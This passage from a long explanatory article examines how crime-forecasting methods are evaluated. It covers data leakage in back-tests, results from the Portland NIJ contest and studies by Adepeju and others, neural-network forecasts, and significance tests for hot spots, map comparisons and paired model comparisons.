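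The methods being compared also have to flag the same amount of area in the same weeks. White and Hunt report that researchers disagree about which mapping method is best, partly because they use different terms and scores and do not always state their starting settings.

### How later information gets into a test

Leakage is the use of information that a forecaster could not have had at the time. Its crudest form comes from splitting the records at random instead of by date. Suppose burglars hit one street six times in ten days. A random split puts some of those days in the training data and others in the test data, so the model forecasts part of the series after training on the rest of it. In real use, it would have to flag the street before the series began, or early in it.

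Splitting by date prevents this. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) trained on the first 90% of their period and tested on the last 10%. They also dropped the last training examples before the split, because each example covers several consecutive half-days and these last ones overlapped with the test data. That was cautious, since a real forecaster would know about the days just before the forecast.

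A second form is tuning on the test period, which could badly distort a back-test. When Flaxman and colleagues tried a very large number of settings for one-week burglary forecasts in Portland, 44% of them scored zero on past data, while the best scored far above the rest. Someone who picks the best of thousands of settings by their scores on the test weeks will partly be picking the luckiest.

Adepeju and Evans (2018), in *Determining the optimal spatial and temporal thresholds that maximize the predictive accuracy*, ran a search of this kind on South Chicago. Their method, the scan statistic, comes from the study of disease outbreaks and identifies circles where recent events are unusually dense. They tried a range of values for its spatial and temporal thresholds and compared the mean hit rates over 100 successive one-day forecasts. Accuracy fell as the spatial threshold grew, but changing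 the temporal threshold made no notable difference once it reached 30 days. Such a search helps in choosing settings, but its best hit rate probably overstates their accuracy slightly, so they need to be tested on a fresh set of days.

Late records are harder to guard against. Suppose a family comes home on 14 June and finds that someone broke in on 2 June. A forecaster working on 8 June could not have known about the burglary, but a file downloaded a year later lists it under 2 June, and a back-test that ignores the delay will use it. If the file shows when police entered each record, the analyst can filter on that date. If not, leaving a gap of a week or two between the last training day and the forecast removes most of the problem.

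Other inputs can leak in the same way. Albors Zumel and colleagues gave their model visitor counts based on mobile phone data, up to and including the half-day before each forecast. The supplier updates the data weekly, so a police force planning tonight's shift would not have this afternoon's figures.

### Four methods over 100 days

Adepeju and colleagues compared four methods on 100 successive days, from late September 2011 to early January 2012, and let each mark 20% of the area. Two were the kernel density map and the self-exciting model. The third was the scan statistic. The fourth, the prospective hot-spot map, surrounds each crime with a zone of raised risk that reaches 400 metres and fades over two months. These are the average daily hit rates, in per cent, with the random baseline in the last column:

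| | Self-exciting | Prospective | Kernel | Scan | Random, past-crime cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camden, shoplifting | 91.5 | 85.1 | 74.3 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Camden, violence | 59.7 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 26.3 |
| Camden, burglary | 47.4 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 23.9 |
| South Chicago, vehicle theft | 39.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 | 32.0 | 29.8 |
| South Chicago, assault | 42.2 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
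| South Chicago, burglary | 51.5 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 36.4 | 30.1 |

The self-exciting model came first every time, but its lead over the kernel map ranged from 17 percentage points to less than one. For shoplifting, the kernel map did worse than random picks from cells with past shoplifting. The scan statistic twice did slightly worse than the random baseline.

The South Chicago results suggest that much of the self-exciting model's advantage may come from using a longer period of records, rather than from its aftershocks. For vehicle theft, the fitted model had no aftershock part. It was a fixed map of the roughly seven months of records before the test began, whereas the kernel map used only the latest 60 days. For assault and burglary, less than 1% of the model's marked cells changed from one day to the next. A plain seven-month count might have done nearly as well, but the study had no such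 baseline, so this explanation remains a guess.

The more accurate forecast was also the more scattered one in cases besides Camden burglary. Of the four methods, the self-exciting model marked the least clustered cells in five of the six comparisons, and the kernel map marked the most clustered cells in five. The exception for the self-exciting model was vehicle theft in South Chicago, where, without aftershocks, its cells formed more compact groups.

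Adepeju and colleagues also checked whether the methods caught the same crimes. For shoplifting they mostly did, and the self-exciting model caught all but ten of the 223 crimes that any method caught. But in South Chicago, the scan statistic caught about 7% of burglaries that every other method missed, despite having the lowest hit rate of the four. The researchers suggest combining methods. A fair test would have to limit the combination to the same 20% of the map, because marking every cell that any of the four picked would cover far more of it.

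Daily hit rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 to 30 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since Camden had little more than two shoplifting offences a day. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a difference between two averages is larger than such noise.

### The Portland contest

The surest way to prevent leakage is to collect forecasts before the crimes happen. The National Institute of Justice did this in its Portland contest. Entrants had until the end of 28 February 2017 to submit, and every forecast period began on 1 March. The institute released data on calls to the police monthly at first, then every few days near the deadline. Some records were still late, and the institute planned another release on 6 March for any missing calls from the last two days of February.

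An entrant could submit up to 20 forecasts, one for each of four crime categories in each of five forecast periods. The institute scored each forecast by the PAI, which it called effectiveness, and by the PEI*, which it called efficiency. It ran separate divisions for students, small teams and large businesses, with 40 prizes in each and $1.2 million in prize money overall.

Hunt (2018) reports in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* that the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) tested 62 algorithms, the largest such comparison known at the time. No algorithm did well across all the categories and periods. In the NIJ's list of winners, two teams in the large-business division took nine prizes each. Mohler and Porter won all nine of theirs for the PAI, while Flaxman and colleagues won seven for the PEI* and two for the PAI. Each team had tuned its forecasts to the score on which it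 won most of its prizes.

Mohler and Porter tuned their grid as well as their model. They fixed the cells at the smallest allowed size, then used a search routine to adjust the cells' height and to shift and rotate the whole grid to maximize the PAI on past data. Rotation raised the PAI from 78.8 to 85.0 for street crime and from 13.6 to 18.1 for burglary. Some of this gain may be useful in practice, since a tilted grid can follow a diagonal street. But police have little use for gains that come only from where the cell borders happen to fall.

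For each forecast, they fitted a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, and a regression in which the influence of past crimes fades with time. They chose between the two by testing both on the spring of 2016. By their own results, the chosen model did better in only nine of the 20 forecasts, so testing on one earlier spring was no better than choosing at random. The two models' scores were usually close.

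The table gives the results of the better of the two models, whether or not they submitted it. They marked about 0.17% of the city.

| | First week: caught / total | PAI | Three months: caught / total | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 / 20 | 29.5 | 8 / 268 | 17.6 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 3 / 71 | 24.9 | 55 / 805 | 40.3 |
| Street crime | 99 / 629 | 92.8 | 1,253 / 8,480 | 87.0 |
| All calls | 392 / 3,876 | 59.5 | 5,570 / 55,744 | 58.8 |

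A forecast that captures 15% of three months' street crime in a quarter of a square mile is impressive, and a force could plausibly cover that area, but one that captures only eight of 268 burglaries is of little use. In the two-week burglary forecast, one of Mohler and Porter's models had a PAI 14.3 points higher than the other's because it captured one more burglary.

The winners' list has signs of the same problem. Four students tied on both scores for the one-week burglary forecast, and again for the two-week one, most likely because none of their forecasts captured a burglary. Among small teams, eight entrants shared the top PEI* for one week of burglary, probably because their forecasts each captured the same one or two burglaries.

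The 20 forecasts also aren't separate tests, because all the periods started on the same day and so include the first week of March. The competition covered one spring in one city, so it doesn't show whether the same teams would have won a year later or in Chicago.

### What the winning model added

The contest ranked entrants against each other, and its rules included no baseline. Flaxman and colleagues later partly filled this gap by running an ordinary kernel density map with textbook settings on the same 20 tasks. Their own model beat it in 18. The average gain was 0.16 on the PEI*, or about 16 more crimes caught for every 100 that a hindsight map could have caught in the same area.

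Their model has two parts. The first is a set of kernel maps, one for each of several past periods, with learned weights so that last month can count for more or less than last year. The second is a Gaussian process, a smooth surface over space and time that picks up patterns the kernel maps miss. Without the surface, the PEI* fell by only 0.05 on average, and the simpler version did at least as well in a quarter of the tasks. So roughly two thirds of the gain came from using kernel maps better. Flaxman and colleagues likewise conclude that simple, well-tuned models achieve much of what people credit to complex ones.

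This also means that the 0.16 overstates the model's advantage over a competent analyst. The researchers searched a huge range of settings for their own model but did not tune the kernel map. The result is still relevant to police forces, many of which probably run kernel maps on default settings.

The gain depended on the crime and the period. It was largest for rare crimes over short periods, where the plain kernel map often captured no crimes. For burglary over two and three months, the kernel map did better. For all calls combined, past locations were largely enough to predict where Portland's police would be busy the next month. There was little room to improve, because the best entrant already reached a PEI* of nearly 0.9 for a single week and about 0.97 for longer periods.

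The model therefore helped most where a score is based on the fewest crimes. Flaxman and colleagues checked whether they had just been lucky in the first week of March by splitting the three months into 13 weeks and forecasting each in turn. Scores varied a lot from week to week, but there was little sign that the first week was special.

Hunt concludes from the contest that forecasters need a longer period to do well at burglary, because repeat burglaries are less common than repeats of other crimes. But Flaxman and colleagues found that adding weeks barely raised the best score any entrant achieved for burglary, though it did raise the best score for car theft. They suspect that much burglary may be too random for any method to forecast from past calls. The contest data cover only one spring in one city, which is not enough to settle the question.

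Cell size mattered less than the entrants' efforts to tune it might suggest. Hunt found that smaller cells and a smaller total forecast area were each associated with a higher PAI but not a higher PEI*. He warns that a department's scores could rise simply because it switched to smaller cells. Flaxman and colleagues gained only 0.019 on the PEI* by changing their cell dimensions from the usual 600-foot squares, and 0.029 by rotating the grid. When Adepeju and colleagues reran their London and Chicago tests with 150-metre cells, the results hardly changed.

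### Neural networks since the contest

The figure the public is most likely to have heard comes from *Event-level prediction of urban crime* (Rotaru, Huang and colleagues, 2022). News reports said that its algorithm predicted crime in Chicago a week ahead with 90% accuracy. The 90% was an average AUC for areas about 1,000 feet across. AUC measures how well the model ranked cases with a crime above cases without one, so the figure does not mean that nine out of ten predicted crimes took place. In the invented 400-cell city, an AUC of 0.94 went with a precision of 10%.

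Albors Zumel and colleagues forecast crime for the next 12 hours in cells of 0.2 square kilometres in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, using records from 2019 to 2023. Their network processes the data as a series of frames, like a video. Each frame covers half a day and has 16 by 16 cells with 39 layers: one for whether a crime occurred, 12 for visitors and the mix of places they visit, and 26 for census facts such as income and age. The network takes either two days or two weeks of frames as input and predicts crime in the next one.

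With all five crime types combined, it found more than 65% of the cells that had a crime, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false (precision below 10%). That is still better than chance, since only about 0.6% to 2% of cells had a crime in any half-day, depending on the city. But the researchers kept only sequences with at least two crimes in the 16-by-16 section, which makes the task easier. If those crimes could fall in the half-day to be forecast, a police force could not make the same selection in advance.

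They also report a more lenient score, which counts an alarm as correct even if the crime was in an adjoining cell. This raises precision to around 50%, but it also raises the score of a random guess. In Baltimore, where about 2% of cells have a crime, a random guess would be counted as correct about 17% of the time if crimes fell independently, because a crime in the chosen cell or any of its eight neighbours would count.

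The network's lead over simpler models is hard to judge because each model marked every cell to which it gave a probability above 50%, so they marked different amounts of ground. Logistic regression and a random forest found fewer than 30% of the cells with a crime, less than half the network's share. But logistic regression had nearly the same precision as the network. If 100 cells have a crime and precision is 8%, finding 65 of them takes about 810 marked cells, and finding 30 takes 375. The network therefore marked roughly twice as much of the map as logistic regression. Precision normally falls as a model marks more cells, so the network does seem somewhat better, but only a comparison at equal coverage would show by how much.

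Adding the visitor data to the crime and census layers slightly raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The relative gain was about 2% when the network used two weeks of history and between 3% and 7% when it used only two days. Albors Zumel and colleagues warn against using the forecasts to allocate patrols, because the many false alarms could lead to overpolicing.

The 2026 study *Optimal prediction threshold and spatial characteristics of burglary crime across cities* used larger cells, one kilometre wide, and forecast burglary one day ahead in eight cities. With 5% of the map marked, its network found 30% of the cells with a burglary in Chicago, 44% in New York and 99.98% in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is so high because the researchers laid their grid over a rectangle around each city, and San Francisco's is mostly water. Five per cent of that rectangle is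 130 cells, or about 130 square kilometres, so the network could have marked all of the city's land, which covers only about 120 square kilometres.

The researchers also used the test data to find the best number of cells to mark in each city, which somewhat inflates the scores at those settings. Their main score, called PEI, is the F1 score adjusted for cell size, so it cannot be compared with the PEI* from Portland. They did not aim to show that their network was more accurate than other methods, and they included no baseline.

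Neither of these studies compares its network with a plain count of past crimes. Logistic regression comes closest, but it used at most two weeks of crime history, plus the other layers, whereas a simple count could cover several years. It would be easy to mark the cells with the most crimes over the previous few years, matching the number the network marked each half-day, and compare the hit rates. Until someone does this on the same data, nobody can say how much of the network's performance comes from identifying streets that usually have crime.

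### Agreement with later records

Even that test would measure only how well a forecast agrees with later records. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, but police record 80 in one and 40 in the other because residents of the second report less often. A model trained on these records will mark the first. If nothing changes the following year, its hit rate in the back-test will be 67%, while marking the second would give 33%, even though each neighbourhood has half of the burglaries.

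The precautions against leakage do not help here, because the training and test records have the same gap. Collecting forecasts in advance, as in Portland, does not help either. Albors Zumel and colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing offences that people are more likely to report and leaving out drug crime, but the back-test cannot show whether that was enough.

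## Statistical tests on crime maps and on forecast scores

Even if police recorded every crime, chance would still affect a forecast's score. In a week with 20 burglaries, one burglar choosing a different street can change the hit rate by five percentage points. Significance tests help an analyst judge whether a pattern on a map, or a gap between two scores, is larger than chance would usually produce.

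Every such test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise description of how the data would arise if nothing interesting were going on. The analyst calculates a statistic from the real data, then works out the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant. Rejection means only that the data fit this particular null hypothesis badly, so the analyst learns little from it if nobody believed the hypothesis to begin with.

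### Whether crime is clustered at all

The nearest-neighbour index compares how close together crimes are with how close they would be by chance. Columbia Public Health's *Hot Spot Spatial Analysis* defines it as the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, divided by the average expected if the same number of points lay at random over the same area:

NNI = d / (0.5 × √(A / N))

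Here d is the observed average distance, A the area and N the number of crimes. Values below 1 suggest clustering, and values above 1 suggest more even spacing than chance would produce. A z score, the difference between the observed and expected values divided by its standard error, shows whether the departure from 1 is significant. At the 5% level, the z score must be above 1.96 or below -1.96.

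The index can suggest clustering simply because the study area includes land where nobody lives or works. Suppose the invented city of 400 cells covers 25 square kilometres, half of it lake, forest and railway land, and has 200 crimes with an observed distance of 120 metres. Over the whole city, the expected distance is 177 metres, so the index is 0.68 and the z score is −8.7, which looks like overwhelming evidence of clustering. Over the 12.5 square kilometres where people live and work, the expected distance is only 125 metres. The index is then 0.96 and the z score about −1.1, so nearly all of the apparent clustering disappears.

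Approximate coordinates cause a similar problem. If a data file puts every crime on a block at the midpoint of the street, many nearest-neighbour distances are zero, and the index falls even if the crimes were not close together.

A single average also doesn't show the distance at which crimes cluster. Moews (2025), in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, uses the whole distribution of nearest-neighbour distances in Chicago. If crimes were scattered at random, with λ crimes per unit of area, a share 1 − exp(−λπr²) of them would have a neighbour within distance r. In the 25-square-kilometre city, that share is 22% for a distance of 100 metres, so a much larger share would suggest clustering at that scale. The null hypothesis is still a random scatter over the whole area, so the lake causes the same problem.

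Moran's I is a statistic for counts in areas. It measures whether neighbouring areas have similar counts:

I = (n / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of areas, xᵢ is the count in area i, x̄ is the average count, wᵢⱼ is 1 if areas i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the w's. When two neighbours are both above average or both below it, their product is positive and raises I. Northern Kentucky University's *Moran's I method* compares it to an ordinary correlation coefficient with weights for how connected two areas are. Under the null hypothesis, the counts have no spatial arrangement, and the expected value is −1 / (n − 1), which is close to zero for any real city.

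Chakravorty (1995), in *Identifying Crime Clusters*, used Moran's I to check STAC, a program many police departments then used to draw ellipses around hot spots. STAC drew 12 ellipses around 238 aggravated assaults in central Philadelphia. But across the area's 125 census block groups, Moran's I was 0.009 against an expected −0.008 (z = 0.32), so the map's overall pattern could not be distinguished from chance.

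Chakravorty then concluded that the assaults were random and contained no clusters, though local ones might still exist. That goes too far, because a test can fail to reject a false null hypothesis, particularly with few crimes. Moran's I can also miss concentration. In the invented city, the 20 busiest cells have half of the crimes. If no two of them touched, Moran's I would be near zero, but a forecast that marked all 20 would still have a hit rate of 50%.

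A second trial in the same study shows that a single significant result can be unreliable. Chakravorty deleted 138 of the assaults at random, and the remaining 100 gave a z score of 2.04, just past the cut-off for significance. Random deletion cannot create real clusters in a random pattern, so either the full set had a weak pattern that the first test missed, or the second result arose by chance.

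### Why a random scatter is a weak null hypothesis

Chakravorty lists two assumptions in complete spatial randomness, the usual null hypothesis for points on a map. Uniformity means that every location is equally likely to receive a crime, and independence means that one crime does not affect where others occur. Uniformity is false in every city, because people, shops and parked cars are not spread evenly. An analyst who rejects this null hypothesis may therefore have detected only the concentration of people and property in the city centre.

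A more useful null hypothesis keeps the known unevenness and randomises only what is being tested. Chakravorty suggested replacing equal squares with census block groups, which each have around 1,000 residents. This helps with assaults between neighbours but less with shoplifting, which depends on where the shops are. Adepeju and colleagues' baseline, which picks cells at random from those with past crime, can also serve as a null hypothesis because it roughly accounts for shop locations.

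Wheeler (2015), in *The spatial clustering of hits-vs-misses in shootings using Ripley's K*, tested whether shootings in which someone was hit clustered differently from those in which everyone was missed. He kept the location of every shooting fixed and randomised only which ones counted as hits. The lakes, street layout and address matching are therefore the same in the real and simulated data, so they cannot produce a false result.

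Shuffling dates works in a similar way, and tests independence separately from uniformity. In the Knox test, the analyst counts the pairs of crimes that are close in both space and time, then shuffles the dates among the locations many times, recounting after each shuffle. Places that always have a lot of burglary still have it after every shuffle, so if the real data contain more close pairs than the shuffled data, this suggests that burglaries follow one another. Adepeju (2017), in *Investigating the Repeat and Near-Repeat Patterns in Sub-categories of burglary crime*, ran this test on three kinds of burglary in San Francisco and found a distinct repeat pattern in each. These patterns matter for the tests below, many of which assume that crimes are independent.

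### Which cells stand out

The Getis-Ord statistic, Gi*, helps police locate clusters of crime as well as detect them. It adds up the crimes in a cell and its neighbours and compares the total with what the city average would give. The null hypothesis is that the city's observed counts are arranged at random among the cells.

In the invented city, the average is half a crime per cell, so a block of nine cells should have 4.5. Suppose one block has 12 and the standard deviation of the counts across all cells is 1.2. The standard error for a block of nine is then about 3.6, and the z score is (12 − 4.5) / 3.6, or 2.1. The cell at the centre is a significant hot spot at the 5% level, meaning that the block has more crimes than a shuffle would usually put there. Residents there are not necessarily at higher risk, since the block may just have more people in it. With counts this low, the z score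 is also only approximate.

A related statistic, the local version of Moran's I, multiplies a cell's departure from the average by its neighbours' departures. Chakravorty calculated it for the 100 remaining assaults and picked out 12 block groups, five because their value exceeded the mean and seven because it exceeded the mean by one standard deviation. Some areas exceed the mean even in random data, so these cut-offs have the same fault that Chakravorty found in STAC.

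Testing every cell produces false alarms even when the p-values are correct. Suppose a map has 400 independent cells and no real hot spots, and the analyst tests each cell at the 5% level. On average, 400 × 0.05 = 20 cells will come out as significant, enough to fill the whole patrol list of the 20-cell forecast. In practice the cells are not independent, because the nine-cell blocks around two adjoining cells share six cells. The average number of false alarms is still about 20, but they come in clumps, which makes them look more like real hot spots.

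The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value limit by the number of tests. With 400 cells, each cell needs a p-value of 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125 or less, which keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Some real hot spots also fail this stricter test. The block with 12 crimes no longer qualifies and would need 19.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged cells. In the Benjamini-Hochberg version, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no larger than 0.05 × k / 400. All cells up to that position count as significant. If 30 cells pass, the 30th has a p-value of at most 0.00375. On average, no more than 5% of flagged cells should be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or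 have certain kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but its limits for 400 cells are about 6.6 times lower.

For a patrol list, the false discovery rate is usually the more sensible choice, because one wasted stop among 20 does little harm and insisting on no false alarms may leave almost no cells to patrol.

The space-time scan statistic deals with multiple testing in another way. The original version, which Martin Kulldorff introduced in 1997, assumes that counts follow a binomial or Poisson distribution, as *A Generalization of Ripley’s K Function for the Detection of Spatial Clustering* (2022) explains. The analyst moves circles of many sizes over the map. In the space-time version each circle also has a range of dates, which makes it a cylinder. For each one, the analyst compares the number of crimes inside, c, with the number expected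 under the null hypothesis, E. In the Poisson version, the score for a cylinder with more crimes than expected is

LLR = c × ln(c / E) + (C − c) × ln((C − c) / (C − E))

where C is the total number of crimes. A cylinder with 12 crimes, where 4.5 were expected out of 200, scores 4.4.

No simple formula gives the p-value of the highest score among thousands of overlapping cylinders, so the analyst uses a Monte Carlo method. A computer generates, say, 999 random data sets under the null hypothesis, each with the same number of crimes as the real data, scans each in the same way and keeps only its highest score. If 30 of these 999 scores are at least as high as the real data's highest score, the p-value is (30 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.031. It needs no further correction for the number of cylinders, because the test compares the real data's highest score with the highest score from each random data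 set.

A significant result means that, under the null hypothesis, a cluster this strong would rarely appear anywhere on the map. It does not establish the cluster's exact borders. Moews points out that scans often use circles because circles are compact, and that this can bias the shape of the clusters they find. A run of robberies along a main road would need either several circles or one that also covers quiet side streets. If the simulated crimes are independent but real burglaries come in series (near-repeats), one active burglar can also produce a significant cluster that disappears once he is arrested.

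### Why a significant cluster is not a validated forecast

All these tests concern crimes that have already happened. A significant cluster in June's records is evidence that June's crimes were not distributed as the null hypothesis assumes, but testing a forecast for July requires July's records.

Adepeju and colleagues' back-test shows that strong statistical evidence of a cluster does not guarantee a good forecast. To turn the scan statistic into a forecast, they kept the clusters that lasted until the latest day. They ranked cells by their cluster's p-value, then by distance from its centre, and selected them in that order until they covered 20% of the area. Cells with the strongest statistical evidence of a recent cluster therefore ranked first, but the method had the lowest hit rate of the four in five of the six comparisons. The researchers suggest that in South Chicago it may have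 had too few past crimes to estimate the normal level well.

A cell can also belong near the top of a forecast without being statistically significant. In the invented city, a cell with three burglaries every month has six times the average, but the Poisson p-value for any one month is about 0.014, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 400 cells. A forecaster should still mark the cell, because choosing patrol areas means ranking the cells as well as possible. The phrase "statistically significant hot spots" in a vendor's brochure is therefore little evidence of accuracy until someone reports the hot spots' hit rate in a later period.

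### Whether two maps have the same pattern

An analyst may want to compare this year's burglaries with last year's, or police stops with violent crime. These comparisons need a null hypothesis other than randomness, because two maps can both be heavily clustered and have nothing in common. The University of Pennsylvania's *Comparative Analyses of Point Patterns* explains that independence is the natural null hypothesis for testing whether two kinds of event tend to occur near each other. To test whether the pattern has changed, an analyst can use the null hypothesis that each area's share of the total is the same in both maps.

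Martin Andresen's spatial point pattern test is a popular way to check whether areas' shares of crime have changed between two maps. One map is the base and the other is the test map. The computer draws a random 85% of the test map's crimes, without replacement, and calculates each area's percentage of the sample. It repeats this 200 times. For each area, the analyst drops the five lowest and five highest percentages and keeps the range of the rest. If the area's percentage on the base map is within that range, the area counts as similar. The S-index is the share of areas that count as similar, from 0 to 1. Researchers often call two maps alike if the index reaches 0.8, but this threshold is a rule of thumb borrowed from correlations and has no statistical basis.

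Resampling 85% of the crimes understates chance variation. Suppose an area has eight of the 200 crimes in the test map, or 4%. Each draw has 170 crimes and can include at most those eight, so the top of the range cannot exceed 8 / 170, or 4.7%. If the area had ten of 200 crimes in the base map, or 5%, it counts as different, although chance could easily produce a gap between eight and ten crimes (an ordinary test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.63). The resampling measures how much the map changes when some records are left out, which is much less than it varies from one year to the next.

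The result also depends on which map is used as the base. If an area has no crimes in the test map, every draw gives 0%, so a single crime in the base map is enough for the area to count as different. If the maps are swapped, the range runs from 0% to 0.6%, which includes the base map's 0%, so the same area counts as similar.

Empty areas, by contrast, raise the index. Suppose a city has 10,000 street segments and 1,000 crimes in each of two years, with no segment having more than one crime over the two years. The 8,000 segments with no crime in either year count as similar, so the S-index is at least 0.8 even though no segment had crime in both years. A "robust" version leaves out areas that are empty in both maps. Anyone quoting an S-index for small areas should use the robust version and state how many areas had any crime.

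*Testing for similarity in area‐based spatial patterns* (Wheeler, Steenbeek and Andresen, 2018) sets out two alternatives to Andresen's earlier test. The first tests the difference in proportions in each area, corrects for multiple comparisons, and then looks at how large the differences are. The second is a multinomial logistic regression, which models how likely an event is to be of one type or another depending on its location, and can also follow changes over continuous time. According to its 2020 documentation, *sppt_diff*, a software version of the proportions method, offers chi-square tests or Fisher's exact test for each area and uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction by default. The proportions method treats both maps the same way, so it no longer matters which is the base.

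In *Buffalo shootings paper published*, Wheeler applies the proportions method to New York shootings before and after 1 March 2020. He divided the city into squares about 1,600 feet wide and kept the 1,655 that had at least one shooting. Without a correction, the share of shootings changed significantly in 174 squares. If the tests' false-positive rate was really 5%, chance alone would produce about 83 such results, so nearly half of the 174 could have been false alarms. After the correction, 25 squares remained, and the share had risen in all of them.

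The correction also raised the S-index from about 89% to 98% for the same shootings, because the index counts an area as similar whenever the test finds no significant difference. A stricter test or a smaller sample therefore makes two maps look more alike. A very large sample does the opposite. Wheeler, Steenbeek and Andresen compared more than four million police stops in New York with more than 800,000 violent crimes and found significant differences in nearly every area, though often trivial ones. With samples that large, the size of each difference is more useful than the p-value.

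For small samples, Wheeler advises in *Spatial sample size suggestions for SPPT analysis* using no more than 0.85 areas per crime to detect very large changes, and preferably 0.45. Ratcliffe's method doesn't use areas. It combines nearest-neighbour distances from random points with a Monte Carlo simulation, and can detect crime moving within a district even when the district's total is unchanged.

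Similarity between years suggests that past records are a reasonable guide for forecasting. But the S-index gives a cell with one crime the same weight as a cell with 50, so two years could score as similar because they agree in hundreds of quiet cells, even if they disagree in the 20 that matter for patrols. The hit rate of last year's busiest cells directly measures whether crime stays concentrated in them.

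### How uncertain a hit rate is

Of the 200 crimes recorded that month, 40 fell within the 20-cell forecast, a hit rate of 20%. Although the analyst counted every recorded crime, the hit rate needs a margin of error because a force wants to know how the forecast would do in other months. If each crime were an independent trial with the same chance of a hit, the 95% Wilson confidence interval would run from 15% to 26%.

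With few crimes, the interval is very wide. Mohler and Porter's forecast caught one of 20 burglaries, for which the same method gives an interval of about 1% to 24%. The underlying value of their PAI, reported as 29.5, could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 140, and a difference within that range does not justify ranking one forecaster above another.

Real crimes are not independent trials. If the 200 crimes came in pairs, with both crimes of each pair in the same cell, the forecast would have had only 100 independent trials, and the interval would widen to between 13% and 29%. Calculating the interval from daily hit rates partly corrects for this, because all the crimes on one day then count as a single observation. Across Adepeju and colleagues' 100 test days, the self-exciting model had an average hit rate of 59.7% for violence in Camden, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points.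 Dividing that standard deviation by √100 gives a standard error of about 2 points and an interval from roughly 56% to 64%. This calculation still assumes that the days are independent of one another.

### Whether one forecast is better than another

Two forecasts for the same city and month share much of their luck, because both face the same crimes. A paired test uses this by looking only at where they differ. McNemar's test does so crime by crime. Suppose models A and B mark the same amount of area, and the 200 crimes fall like this:

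| | B caught | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A caught | 30 | 10 |
| A missed | 4 | 156 |

Model A has a hit rate of 20% and model B has 17%. The 30 crimes that both caught and the 156 that both missed contain no information about which is better, so the comparison rests on the other 14. Under the null hypothesis that the models are equally good, each of the 14 is as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of ten or more heads in 14 tosses is

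(1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 0.09

where the numbers on top count the ways of getting 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 heads, and 16,384 is 2¹⁴. B could equally well have been the one ahead, so the exact two-sided p-value is twice this, or about 0.18. A lead of three percentage points on 200 crimes is well within what luck would produce.

This does not show that the models are equally good. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +6.6 points, so A might be clearly better. More data could show whether it is. If a test with 400 crimes had 20 hits for A alone and eight for B alone, the p-value would fall to about 0.04.

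Even 0.18 is too low, because the coin-toss calculation treats the 14 crimes as independent. Suppose one burglar committed six of A's ten in a week, all on a street that only A had marked. A's one correct choice then counts as six wins. Counting the series as one event leaves A ahead by five to four, and the two-sided p-value is 1. In general, when crimes repeat close together, the data contain fewer independent events than crimes, so the true p-value is larger than the calculated one.

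Daily scores can also be compared, as Adepeju and colleagues did by applying Wilcoxon's signed-rank test to their 100 pairs of daily hit rates. The analyst subtracts one model's hit rate from the other's for each day, drops the ties, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, then restores the signs and adds up the ranks. If neither model is better, the positive and negative ranks should roughly cancel. Four methods give six pairs, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers a 5% significance threshold to about 0.8% for each pair.

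For burglary in Camden, the self-exciting model beat the kernel map at the 5% level and the other two methods at the 0.1% level. For violence, the prospective map was significantly better than the scan statistic but the kernel map was not, although the two maps had almost the same average hit rate. Adepeju and colleagues take this as proof that pairing reveals differences the averages don't. But it doesn't show that the prospective map is better than the kernel map. That needs a direct test between the two, because results just inside and just outside the significance limit can differ by very little.

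The Wilcoxon test also requires the daily differences to be independent. Adepeju and colleagues recognised that crime levels are correlated over time and assumed that the gap between two models does not depend on the crime rate. That assumption may not make the differences independent. If a burglar spends a week on a street that only one model marks, that model will do better for several days running, even if the city's crime total stays the same.

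The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, allows for such runs. The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have the same expected score, or more generally the same expected loss. The statistic is the average difference divided by a standard error that includes the correlation between days:

DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

where d̄ is the average daily difference, T is the number of days, and V is the variance of the differences plus twice their covariances with the differences one day later, two days later and so on. Suppose A leads by four points on average over 100 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the days were independent, the statistic would be 2.0 and the p-value just under 0.05. If the correlation is 0.3 between successive days, 0.1 at two days and zero after that, V is 1.8 times as large. The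 statistic drops to 1.5 and the p-value rises to about 0.14.

A block bootstrap handles the same problem without a formula for the standard error, and works for nearly any score. The analyst cuts the test period into blocks of, say, two weeks, draws blocks at random with replacement until they add up to the original length, and recalculates the difference between the models' scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Each block covers the whole city for consecutive days, so crimes in neighbouring cells stay together, as does any burglary series that falls within one block.

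The blocks must be longer than a typical series, and there must be enough of them to give a trustworthy interval. A hundred days contain only seven two-week blocks, which is too few, while a year contains 26. A force choosing between two models with similar hit rates will therefore probably need at least a year of test days, and longer for a rare crime.

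## What a crime map can and cannot show about risk

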